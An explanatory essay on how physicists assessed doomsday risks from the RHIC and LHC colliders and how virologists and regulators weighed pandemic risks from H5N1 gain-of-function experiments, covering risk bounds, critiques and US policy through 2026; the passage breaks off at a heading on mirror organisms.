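In July 1999 *Scientific American* printed a letter from a reader, Walter Wagner, about black holes at Brookhaven's collider. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that black holes were not a credible danger but mentioned that the collider might produce "strangelets". According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article, this was apparently an afterthought. Wilczek called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but reporters soon began asking about it.

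Strangelets are hypothetical lumps of matter made of up, down and strange quarks. The protons and neutrons in ordinary nuclei are made of only up and down quarks. Identical quarks cannot share the same state, so packing many together forces some into high-energy states. Replacing some of them with strange quarks would make more low-energy states available. Strange quarks are heavier, which adds energy, but physicists could not rule out that the mixture was more stable than ordinary matter.

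A positively charged strangelet would be harmless, because it would gather electrons and behave like a heavy atom. A negative one would attract a nucleus and absorb it. If strange matter naturally had a negative charge, the strangelet would then capture electrons until it was negative again, and absorb another nucleus. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (1999), Dar, De Rújula and Heinz describe how this might continue until the Earth was a ball about 100 metres in radius.

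Vacuum decay would be even worse. Empty space may not be in its lowest-energy state, much as water can stay liquid below its freezing point until something disturbs it. If a violent enough collision pushed a tiny region into a lower state, the change would spread outwards at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

Black holes were not a serious concern at RHIC, because gravity there would be about 10<sup>22</sup> times too weak to form one. But in some theories, space has extra dimensions too small to notice, and gravity is much stronger at tiny distances. If one of these theories were right, the LHC might make microscopic black holes. Physicists expected them to evaporate almost instantly, as Stephen Hawking had predicted, but nobody had seen a black hole evaporate. If one were stable and became trapped inside the Earth, it might slowly consume the planet.

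### The cosmic-ray argument

Cosmic rays, which are mostly fast atomic nuclei from space, have been colliding with other matter for billions of years, often at higher energies than any collider can reach. If such collisions could destroy planets or stars, astronomers should see the results.

The numbers are very large. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, used a method that Piet Hut and Martin Rees had published in 1983. They estimated that about 10<sup>47</sup> collisions between iron nuclei at RHIC's energy had taken place in the part of the universe that could have affected us. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> collisions in ten years. If none of the natural ones had triggered vacuum decay, the chance that RHIC would do so was below roughly:

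(2 × 10<sup>11</sup>) ÷ 10<sup>47</sup> = 2 × 10<sup>-36</sup>

Gold nuclei are much rarer than iron in cosmic rays, so the bound for gold was weaker, at 2 × 10<sup>-26</sup>.

The Moon's survival was the obvious evidence that strangelets were not a danger, since cosmic rays strike its iron-rich surface with no atmosphere to shield it. But the Moon might have survived because any strangelets produced there broke up. A cosmic ray hits a nucleus that is standing still, so whatever the collision produces flies on at great speed, and a strangelet moving faster than about a tenth of the speed of light would probably break up when it hit another nucleus. In RHIC, two beams meet head-on with equal and opposite momentum, so a strangelet could come out slowly enough to survive.

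Dar and his co-authors looked for natural collisions that were more like RHIC's. Occasionally two cosmic rays meet almost head-on in space. Any slow strangelet they made would drift in the surrounding gas until the gas formed a star, which the strangelet would then consume in an explosion like a supernova. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy every thousand years. From this the three physicists calculated that a single RHIC collision had less than a 1 in 10<sup>19</sup> chance of making a dangerous strangelet. RHIC would produce 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> collisions a year, so over ten years the bound was:

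10<sup>-19</sup> × (2 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × 10 = 2 × 10<sup>-8</sup>

That is 1 in 50 million. But this argument also has a gap. If strangelets lasted longer than a ten-millionth of a second but much less than the millions of years a star takes to form, those in space would decay harmlessly, but one made at RHIC could still reach solid matter and start growing.

Jaffe and colleagues admitted that, on the worst assumptions, no bound based only on observation was completely satisfactory, and they relied mainly on theory. A disaster would require strange matter to be stable, small lumps of it (strangelets) to survive, those lumps to have a negative charge, and the collisions to be able to make them. All four conditions seemed unlikely. Strangelets are cold and dense, so making one in such a hot collision would be like producing an ice cube in a furnace. Using a model fitted to earlier experiments,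 they put the chance that RHIC would ever make a typical dangerous strangelet at about 2 × 10<sup>-35</sup>.

### Dead stars and black holes

The LHC raised the same problem of slow-moving products. *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) assumed for the sake of argument that microscopic black holes were stable, contrary to Hawking's prediction. Electrically charged ones made by cosmic rays would slow down and stop inside the Earth or the Sun, both of which have survived for billions of years. Neutral ones would interact with matter only by gravity and would pass straight through both. The survival of the Earth and Sun is therefore little evidence that a neutral black hole made at the LHC would be safe, because it might move slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to trap it.

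White dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dead stars, fill this gap because they are dense enough to stop even a fast neutral black hole. Giddings and Mangano compared how quickly such a black hole would grow in the Earth and in a dead star. They chose assumptions that made it grow as fast as possible in the Earth and as slowly as possible in the star.

The answer depended on the number of extra dimensions. With four or more, a black hole would need about 100 billion years to grow large inside the Earth, and the Sun will die long before then. With two, the Earth might last only tens of thousands of years, but white dwarfs would have disappeared within thousands of years, and astronomers know of many that are more than a billion years old. The calculation depends on the distance at which gravity starts to behave normally. If that distance is below about 200 ångströms (an ångström is roughly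 the size of an atom), a black hole would grow too slowly in the Earth to matter. If it is above about 15 ångströms, white dwarfs would not have survived. These ranges overlap, so at least one of the two arguments applies in every case.

Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) repeated this kind of analysis in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* for a proposed collider about seven times as powerful as the LHC, and ruled out stable black holes with an electric charge.

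### What a small bound still allows

Adrian Kent multiplied the supernova bound by the 6 billion people then alive and found that it still allowed an expected loss of 120 lives. He was criticising what the RHIC bounds meant and did not claim that the collider was dangerous. The same calculation works for the bounds that Jaffe and his co-authors derived from the Moon. Those bounds varied a great deal, depending on which natural collisions seemed similar enough to RHIC's.

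| Evidence | Upper bound for ten years of RHIC | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Moon: iron hitting iron, at the energy of an older Brookhaven accelerator | 2 × 10<sup>-11</sup> | 0.12 |
| Moon: iron hitting iron, at RHIC's energy | 10<sup>-5</sup> | 60,000 |
| Moon: very heavy nuclei hitting iron, at the older accelerator's energy | 2 × 10<sup>-6</sup> | 12,000 |
| Moon: very heavy nuclei hitting iron, at RHIC's energy | No useful bound | – |
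| Supernovae (Dar and colleagues) | 2 × 10<sup>-8</sup> | 120 |

In the first version of their review, Jaffe and his co-authors calculated a bound of about 1 in 10,000 on one set of assumptions, and said it left "a comfortable margin of error". At that bound, the expected loss is 600,000 lives. Kent later guessed at their reasoning. If RHIC were almost certain to cause a disaster, cosmic rays should have made at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon almost certainly would not have survived. But if the risk were only 1 in 10,000, cosmic rays would have made about one, and the Moon would have had a 37 per cent chance of surviving. The Moon's survival therefore ruled out near-certain disaster at RHIC, but it did not rule out a risk of 1 in 10,000, which nobody would accept.

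Dar and colleagues made a similar mistake when they wrote that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Their bound on the risk was 2 in a billion per year, which adds up to 1 over 500 million years, so it could not rule out a catastrophe in that time.

Kent also compared the bounds with British rules on radioactive waste, under which the highest acceptable risk of killing about five people was one in a million per year. By the same standard, the annual risk of killing 6 billion people would have to be below about 10<sup>-15</sup>, even without counting future generations. Some people at CERN and Brookhaven had discussed a looser standard, under which a man-made risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the risk of extinction from an asteroid, roughly 1 in a billion per year. Kent found this unconvincing because an unavoidable danger does not justify adding an avoidable one.

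In their revised version, Jaffe and his co-authors removed the reassuring phrases, tightened the bounds and thanked Kent. They declined to say what level of risk was acceptable and stressed that their case rested on theory. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, wrote that they had considerably changed the basis of their argument. He accepted that the theoretical case might be enough, but Brookhaven had publicised a different one. As he understood it, the US government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the first version. He knew of no effort to seek new approval, and in April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the first version.

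### Observers live only where nothing went wrong

The bound on vacuum decay had another problem, because it relied on our having survived. Observers can only find that they have survived, a difficulty called observer selection. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), by the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives the example of vacuum decay that destroys a typical region of space every 10,000 years. Everyone alive would still look back on billions of years without a disaster.

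One way around the problem is to look at objects whose destruction would not have killed us. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed into a black hole or a ball of strange matter. Some planets around other stars block part of their star's light as they pass in front of it, so they have not collapsed either. Many stars have also survived for more than 10 billion years. This evidence works for strangelets and black holes but not for vacuum decay, which would spread as fast as light and reach us at the same moment as any sign of it.

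For vacuum decay, Tegmark and Bostrom used the age of the Earth, which formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If disasters strike at random and the average wait is τ, the chance that a region of space survives to time t is:

e<sup>−t/τ</sup>

If such disasters struck a given region of space once every billion years on average, the region would be only about 0.7 per cent as likely to survive for 9.1 billion years as for 4.1 billion. Nearly all observers would then live on planets that formed early, and it would be a remarkable coincidence that ours formed late. Tegmark and Bostrom combined this reasoning with estimates of when habitable planets formed, and concluded with 99.9 per cent confidence that such disasters happen less than about once in a billion years. They assumed that nature produces dangerous collisions at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators do, which put the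 annual risk from accelerators below 1 in a trillion.

Kent objected again, in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*. If a planet faces the same danger every year after it forms, its date of formation is not evidence of how great the danger is. The argument works only if a disaster can also prevent planets from forming later in the same place. Vacuum decay presumably would do that, though asteroids and strangelets would not, so the objection matters less for the one danger that needed this argument. In the longer version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thanked Kent for spotting loopholes and used the Earth's age mainly for vacuum decay.

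His other objection is harder to answer. The factor of 1,000 came from Jaffe and his co-authors, whose most cautious assumptions supported a factor of only about 10. Using 10 instead would raise the bound to 1 in 10 billion per year.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

RHIC had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out the problem of observer selection. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) treat this as an example of a general difficulty. A safety report gives the probability of disaster assuming its own argument is sound, but people need to know the overall probability, allowing for the chance that the argument is wrong.

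Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A mean that the argument is sound. A catastrophe must happen either with a sound argument or with a flawed one, so the two probabilities add up:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. This gives:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

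The upright line means "given". Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the risk would be one in a hundred if it were flawed. Then:

P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.01 × 0.001) ≈ 0.00001

The total is about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the figure in the report. Almost all of it comes from the chance of a flaw, so making the report's figure smaller would barely change the total. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke at a conference in Oxford of probabilities below 10<sup>-40</sup>. Even with a figure that small, the total would still be about one in 100,000 if the chance of a flaw and the risk given a flaw stayed the same.

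Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg tried to estimate how often scientific arguments are flawed. One analysis suggested that medical journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. About 11 per cent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. Ord and his colleagues also mention the lithium-7 mistake at Castle Bravo, which physicists made in an experiment they knew was dangerous.

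None of these figures measures how often physicists get a safety argument wrong. The true rate could be lower, because physics may be more reliable than medicine and a rounding error rarely changes a conclusion, or higher, because journals retract only papers whose faults someone has noticed. The argument by Dar and his co-authors needed about 30 steps, and even a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake in each would give a 0.3 per cent chance of at least one. Critics make mistakes too. In 2015 Kent corrected a bound in his own paper that he had doubled when copying it.

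One objection to the formula is that it seems to forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world. Ord and his co-authors answer that no plausible mechanism connects the two, so holding on to the pencil is just as likely to end the world. They also apply the formula to their own method. In their example, the chance of disaster given a flaw is one in a thousand, and the formula raises a reported risk of one in a billion to one in a million. Even if there is a 90 per cent chance that their method is wrong, the combined estimate is still about one in 10 million.

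### The physicists' reply

Jaffe and his co-authors had given the best reply eight years earlier. They wrote that escaping one of the bounds "does not make dangerous strangelet production more likely". A flaw in the argument about the Moon or supernovae would remove some reassurance, but a disaster would still require strange matter to be stable and negatively charged, and RHIC to be able to make it. In the formula's terms, they thought P(X|not A) was extremely small.

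The disagreement is mostly about this number. For the LHC, Ord and his co-authors supposed that people would accept an expected loss of 1,000 lives and that the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below about 0.15 per cent:

1,000 ÷ 6,500,000,000 ÷ 0.0001 ≈ 0.0015

They thought it would be too bold to assume a figure that low without further argument. But 0.15 per cent is not especially low for something that contradicts most of what physicists believe about black holes. If only the argument about white dwarfs is flawed, a disaster would still require extra dimensions of the right size and black holes that never evaporate but somehow lose their electric charge. Giddings and Mangano could not think of a consistent theory in which a black hole would lose its charge without also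 evaporating.

Independent arguments help a great deal. If two of them each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is one in a million. Ord and his co-authors praised Giddings and Mangano for building their case this way. However, the bounds from the Moon and stars are not fully independent. Both depend on assumptions about how strangelets behave, so a serious error in the theory could undermine both.

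A single figure such as one in a billion therefore deserves little trust unless other arguments support it. The formula does not show that the colliders were dangerous, and the example above is not about them. The case for the LHC is convincing because several different things would all have to be wrong for it to fail. The case for RHIC was also good, but it depended more on theories about a kind of matter that nobody had seen.

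### Reviewers with a stake

*Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) reports that Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, set up the RHIC review after a surge of media questions. He asked for it before the end of July 1999, when the machine was almost ready and experiments were due to begin that autumn. Hut and Rees had considered vacuum decay at the planning stage, in 1983, but Jaffe and his co-authors knew of no earlier detailed study of a strangelet disaster.

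The physicists who assessed these risks knew the physics better than almost anyone, but they also belonged to a profession that wanted the colliders to run. All four reviewers, Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe, Jack Sandweiss and Wilczek himself, had research funding from the Department of Energy, which also funded Brookhaven. *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008) reports that Sandweiss had led a search for strangelets at the laboratory and found none. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz worked in CERN's theory division while CERN was planning similar experiments, and Mangano was at CERN when he and Giddings assessed the LHC.

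RHIC was to some extent competing with CERN for priority. One of its main aims was to create a state of matter in which quarks move almost freely, and many physicists thought that experiments at CERN had already done so. But there is no sign that this rivalry shortened the safety review or changed its conclusions. The CERN theorists defended RHIC, and they wrote that their safety margin was about 53,000 times smaller for ALICE, CERN's own planned LHC experiment with lead nuclei. They advised finding better arguments. On the same assumptions, their upper bound on the chance of catastrophe from ten years of ALICE would have been about 1 in 1,000.

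A shared interest in running the experiments better explains what went wrong. It would help explain why several able physicists called weak bounds comfortable, and why a laboratory with a finished machine did not publicise the correction. This is an inference, since none of them said so, and unfamiliarity with risk analysis would explain the wording almost as well.

The courts did not independently check whether the LHC was safe. In 2008 Wagner and another plaintiff asked a federal court in Hawaii to halt the collider. The court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010.

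Kent wanted outside experts brought in, and he wanted society to agree on acceptable risks before anyone proposed a particular experiment. He also thought that more theoretical work, perhaps with some cautious early experiments, could almost certainly have lowered the bounds on RHIC's risk a great deal, though he accepted that this might have delayed the full programme. Ord and his co-authors suggested having one team assess the danger and another argue that it was real, with the two repeatedly criticising each other's work.

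## Who decides whether to make a dangerous virus more transmissible?

In 2011 two research groups found that altered H5N1 bird flu could spread through the air between ferrets, and critics feared that such a virus might escape and cause a pandemic. Virologists have records of laboratory workers occasionally catching the microbes they study, whereas the physicists who assessed the colliders had no past disasters to count. But these records have not settled how likely such a pandemic is, and by 2015 published estimates of the risk differed by a factor of about 40 million. The US government, which had paid for both projects, has changed the rules on such work several times since then.

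### What the ferret experiments found

H5N1 occasionally infects people who handle birds. It had killed about 60 per cent of people with confirmed infections, but it rarely passed between people. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* explains that virologists worried it might evolve to spread easily among people and stay just as deadly. Ron Fouchier, at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who has laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, independently tried to find out which genetic changes would let the virus spread among mammals. They used ferrets, which virologists generally consider the best animal model for human flu.

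This was gain-of-function research, meaning experiments expected to make a pathogen more transmissible or more virulent. Both groups succeeded. Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, each mutation in his virus already existed in some natural strain of bird flu, though no single strain had them all. That made it more plausible that a similar virus could arise naturally.

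Fouchier and Kawaoka argued that health officials needed to know whether H5N1 could start a pandemic. If so, officials could watch for the same genetic changes in birds and act early. Experts at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) later said they had done this, sending teams to Cambodia when worrying mutations appeared there.

Critics doubted that these benefits justified the danger. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) applied the Nuremberg Code, the rules for medical experiments written after the trials of Nazi doctors. They read it as allowing scientists to risk human lives only if the humanitarian benefit is large enough and there is no safer way to achieve it.

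### Advice that came after the experiments

Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government on research that others might misuse, recommended against publishing them in full. It mainly feared that someone would use the details to make a weapon. In March 2012, after seeing revised manuscripts, the board reversed its advice, and both papers appeared that year.

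The board changed its advice partly because the virus began to look less dangerous. Michael Imperiale, a board member, said the original paper had led the board to believe that the virus killed ferrets infected through the air. Fouchier later explained that it had not, and that it spread less readily than seasonal flu. The board therefore depended on the experimenters to tell it how dangerous their experiment had been. Withholding fission papers in 1940 may have kept useful results from Germany, but withholding the flu papers would not have made an accident in Rotterdam or Wisconsin less likely, because the viruses already existed when the board gave its advice.

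Early in 2012 an international group of flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on experiments that might make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, but the pause lasted until January 2013. The following month the US government published new rules for research with H5N1 and other dangerous microbes, Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research*. In 2013, 22 virologists wrote to *Science* and *Nature* about their interest in similar experiments with H7N9, another deadly bird flu. Klotz and Sylvester (2014) pointed out in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* that no international rules existed for deciding whether such a project should go ahead.

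In 2014 CDC staff took live anthrax bacteria out of a high-containment laboratory, believing they were dead, and sent out a flu sample without knowing it contained a deadly bird flu. That October the White House stopped funding selected gain-of-function experiments on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. It asked for a study of the risks and benefits before deciding what to do next.

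### Two estimates 40 million times apart

The best-known estimate of the risk came out that December. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, started from American reports of laboratory accidents. Between 2004 and 2010, four people caught dangerous microbes in laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment. The laboratories in the reports had operated for 2,044 laboratory-years in total, which gives about 0.2 per cent per laboratory per year. Lipsitch and Inglesby then multiplied this by the chance that one infected worker would start a pandemic, which they put at between 5 and 60 per cent:

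0.2% × 5% = 0.01%

0.2% × 60% ≈ 0.1%

Each laboratory doing this work would therefore have between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic every year. They thought such a pandemic might kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. The higher figure is the death toll if a third of the 7 billion people then alive fell ill and 60 per cent of them died. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, quotes a summary of their results that puts the expected loss at between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths per laboratory per year. Multiplying the lowest probability by the lowest death toll gives only 200, so the figure of 2,000 seems to be based on a higher value for one or the other.

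Fouchier replied in January 2015 in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. Using the same accident reports, he estimated that his laboratory, with ten staff, would have an infection that spread to somebody else less than once in 33 billion years, which is more than twice the age of the universe. He argued that the earlier calculation had ignored his laboratory's precautions, and he lowered his estimate of the risk for each one.

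| Change made by Fouchier | Approximate reduction in risk |
|---|---|
| Counting fewer than 1 viral infection in 70,000 person-years, instead of 4 infections of any kind in 2,044 laboratory-years | 14 times |
| Airtight cabinets, protective equipment, training and working in pairs | 10 times |
| Vaccinating staff | 3 times |
| Giving antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5 times |
| Less virus shed by vaccinated and treated staff | 100 times |
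| Quarantine after exposure | 100 times |
| A virus adapted to ferrets instead of people | 2 times |

Multiplied together, these reductions come to a factor of about 40 million. The reductions for virus shedding and quarantine together account for a factor of 10,000. Fouchier based the quarantine figure on an exposed worker meeting at most one person, instead of the roughly 100 that adults normally meet in five days. He admitted that nobody had measured how well individual safety measures worked, and that his factor of 10 for cabinets and training was an assumption.

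Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, disputed nearly every step. Fouchier had counted only viruses because none of the reported infections involved one. But by a standard statistical rule, seeing no infections in 2,044 laboratory-years lets one be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below 3 in 2,044, not 1 in 2,044. That limit is about 0.15 per cent, little lower than 0.2 per cent. They also thought that vaccines and drugs would make an infected worker perhaps 5 to 8 times less infectious, and only if someone noticed the infection early and the drugs worked on the altered virus. Many workers in the original reports had also been vaccinated, so Fouchier had counted some of that protection twice.

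Their most important objection was that the precautions could all fail together. Multiplying the probabilities that each will fail assumes that each is just as likely to work when the others have failed. But if a technician carries a mislabelled tube to an ordinary laboratory, nobody there will be using an airtight cabinet or know to go into quarantine. The CDC accidents happened in roughly this way.

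The formula for argument failure that Ord and his colleagues applied to colliders shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that Fouchier's reasoning is badly wrong, and that in this case the lowest estimate by Lipsitch and Inglesby is correct:

0.01 × 0.0001 = 0.000001

The risk would then be one in a million per year, about 33,000 times his figure.

The higher estimate also has weaknesses. It rests on only four infections, none of them with a virus. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* notes that none of the 11 laboratory infections reported in those years, at any level of containment, spread to another person. Lipsitch and Inglesby accepted that special precautions should be given some weight and left impartial assessors to decide how much. Their figures are probably too high for a laboratory as careful as Fouchier's,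 but they are still the better starting point for public policy, because a government has to make rules for all the laboratories it funds, including less careful ones.

### If the virus spreads only among ferrets

Fouchier also questioned the death toll. He argued that a virus adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well among people, and that H5N1 might kill far fewer than 60 per cent of those it infected, since people with mild cases rarely see a doctor. None of the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had died. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that only six animals had caught it that way, so the true death rate in ferrets could be as high as 46 per cent.

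They also pointed out that Fouchier's argument weakened the case for the research. The two groups had said that experiments in ferrets would help predict which viruses threatened people. If only a quarter of the viruses made this way were dangerous to humans, the risk would fall by three quarters but still be very high. Health officials who relied on the experiments, however, would be responding to harmless viruses three times out of four. The 2009 pandemic flu virus lacked one of the mutations that experts considered a warning sign, so watching for that mutation could have led them to underestimate the virus.

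In his letter, Fouchier had already denied that his argument made ferret experiments useless. He compared them to research on mice, which immunologists use to study basic questions even though they must check the results before applying them to people. The comparison is a good defence of the experiments as basic science, but a weaker one of the promise that they would give early warning of pandemics, which was the main reason for accepting the risk.

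The National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, for the independent assessment the White House had requested. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that the firm estimated a 0.002 to 0.1 per cent chance each year that an accident in this type of research in the United States would cause a global pandemic. The range covers the whole country, so it implies a lower risk per laboratory than Lipsitch and Inglesby had estimated, but it is far higher than Fouchier's figure. Even after a long professional study, the upper end of the range was 50 times the lower. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, two of the firm's staff, Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), called for more basic research into laboratory accidents.

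### What has escaped before

In 1977 an H1N1 flu virus appeared in China and the Soviet Union and spread around the world. It was almost identical to strains from about 1950. Flu viruses change constantly as they circulate, so someone had very probably kept this one in a freezer. It may have escaped from a laboratory or come from a trial of a live-virus vaccine. The episode suggests that scientific work has already released one flu virus that infected people worldwide. Fouchier wrote that nobody knows what happened, and that laboratories then had little containment and scientists were testing live strains on people. He is right that the episode doesn't show how safe a modern high-containment laboratory is.

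SARS provides clearer examples of laboratory accidents. The 2003 epidemic ended in July, and over the following year laboratory workers in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing caught the virus in separate incidents. Those in Singapore and Taiwan infected nobody else. In Beijing the virus spread outside the laboratory, and nine people fell ill and one died before health officials stopped it. Three accidents are too few to give a reliable rate, but one of them led to further infections, whereas Fouchier put the chance for his own laboratory at no more than 3 in 100,000. Flu would also be harder to stop than SARS, because people can pass it on before they feel sick, while people with SARS are most infectious when they are already very ill.

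Nobody has settled how COVID-19 began. Some scientists think the virus passed to people from wild or farmed animals. Others think it came from a laboratory in Wuhan, the Chinese city where doctors first noticed it, and that researchers may have altered it. No one has publicly identified an infected animal that started the outbreak or shown that a laboratory held the virus beforehand. So the pandemic cannot count as evidence for either side in the dispute over the odds, though the suspicion that the virus came from a laboratory did affect policy.

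### Credit, grants and the next laboratory

The ferret experiments were competitive. Doherty and Thomas wrote in *Dangerous for ferrets* (2012) that other scientists seemed to have tried something similar and failed. Fouchier spoke in Malta before his paper was published, and the audience learned only later that Kawaoka had similar findings. Scientists often announce results early to secure credit, but nothing on record shows that either group skipped a precaution to finish first.

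The voluntary pause is also only weak evidence that these researchers would give up the chance to publish first for safety. Both groups had finished their main experiments and submitted their papers before it began, so they had less to lose by waiting than a group still working toward the result. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen were in a similar position when they signed the letter that led to the Asilomar meeting.

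*Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* reports that both groups' projects were subcontracts of a single NIH award to a research centre in New York. The NIH was paying both rivals and could have stopped either, so it had less reason than most funders to fear that refusing a project would only hand the discovery to a rival. Fouchier declared in his 2015 letter that he had funding from the NIH and the European Union and held a related patent. He was judging the safety of work on which his own grants depended, though that does not make his estimate wrong.

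People often defend risky research by saying that somebody else would do it anyway. Two groups succeeded at about the same time and others were trying, so someone probably would have made a similar virus before long. This is a serious argument if the worry is that a paper will help terrorists, because once one group publishes, the others' silence is pointless. This problem is an instance of the unilateralist's curse. The argument is much weaker for accidents, because a second laboratory that makes the virus roughly doubles the total risk, and a laboratory that holds back removes its own share whatever the others do.

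Fouchier similarly argued that the next flu pandemic was far more likely to start in animals than in a laboratory, because flu pandemics had occurred about every 30 years over the previous century. But the laboratory risk adds to the natural one, as Adrian Kent said of colliders and asteroids. The comparison helps Fouchier's case only if the research makes natural pandemics less likely or less deadly, which Lipsitch and Inglesby doubted.

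### From special review to a ban

In January 2017 the White House published guidance for a special review to replace the funding pause, which the NIH lifted that December. Officials at the Department of Health and Human Services would examine proposals to create more dangerous versions of viruses that might cause a pandemic, and could approve them if the benefits justified the risks and no safer method would work. This was close to the standard Lipsitch and Galvani had wanted, but outsiders could not easily tell how officials applied it. The GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, found that the department did not always share key information about its reviews with the public.

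COVID-19 increased the pressure for stricter rules, as did concern about American-funded experiments in Wuhan on bat viruses distantly related to the one that caused the pandemic. In May 2024 the White House extended special review to more experiments, though fewer than an earlier proposal would have covered, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in *The New York Times* that Marc Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus but complained that the government would still not publish details of the research it reviewed.

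The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order to replace it and to halt federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. According to a summary by the University of Maine, the NIH ended support for such projects in "countries of concern" and in countries with inadequate oversight, and suspended the rest. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that 40 projects were paused. About half involved tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

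The replacement came more than a year later. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal funding for experiments that could do serious harm to society by changing a microbe or toxin in any of seven ways. These include making it more harmful, easier to spread or able to infect new hosts. The ban also covers recreating extinct pathogens and making mirror organisms. Wain-Hobson, a longstanding critic of this research, welcomed the policy in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) and wrote that it prohibits experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

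For research that might fall under the ban, the policy spreads the decision among several people:

1. The scientist in charge states in writing whether the project could produce a banned result.
2. A committee at the scientist's institution, with at least five members who have no stake in the project, helps to assess the risks and benefits.
3. A single national panel of outside experts and officials, also free of conflicts of interest, makes a recommendation, if possible within 90 days.
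4. The agency that would pay for the research decides whether to fund it.

The panel corrects a weakness of the earlier system, in which the department that funded the research also judged its safety. But it reviews only the projects that scientists or agencies refer to it, plus any it picks out when auditing up to a quarter of the cases in which scientists reported no danger. A scientist who fails to report a problem can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy only suggests that journal editors "could consider" reviewing such papers more strictly.

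The policy's effect will depend largely on how officials interpret "significant negative societal consequences". Lipsitch said the policy could turn out to be anything from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The microbiologists' society ASM (2026) warned that the policy's broad categories could block work needed to respond to future outbreaks. The tuberculosis projects suggest that this worry is reasonable. ASM's strategy chief said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should spend money on safer facilities and training instead.

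The new panel is due by 18 October 2026 and the agencies' detailed guidance by mid-November, although another passage of the policy allows until January. NIH said in a notice of 28 July, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), that paused projects would stay paused until it had set its own requirements. It has also drafted a biosafety policy covering all hazardous biological research, which would replace the gene-splicing guidelines it first issued in 1976. The public can comment on the draft until 19 October, according to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026).

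These rules do not bind companies or foreign laboratories that take no US federal money. The policy only encourages them to follow similar rules, and states that stopping all such research in the United States would require a new law.

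## When have researchers given up a line of work because of a possible catastrophe?

Some scientists who had once hoped to make mirror organisms, which would consist of mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life, later warned against making them because they could do lasting harm to life across the whole world. Nobody has made one, and the US policy of July 2026 that ended federal funding for some virus experiments also ended it for attempts to make mirror organisms. Surgeons and drug companies faced a similar choice about whether to continue their work in the 1990s, when virologists found that pig organs might pass a virus to transplant patients, who could then spread it and cause a pandemic. Mirror organisms are the better example of researchers giving something up, because pig transplants resumed and are now in clinical trials.

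### Left-handed and right-handed molecules

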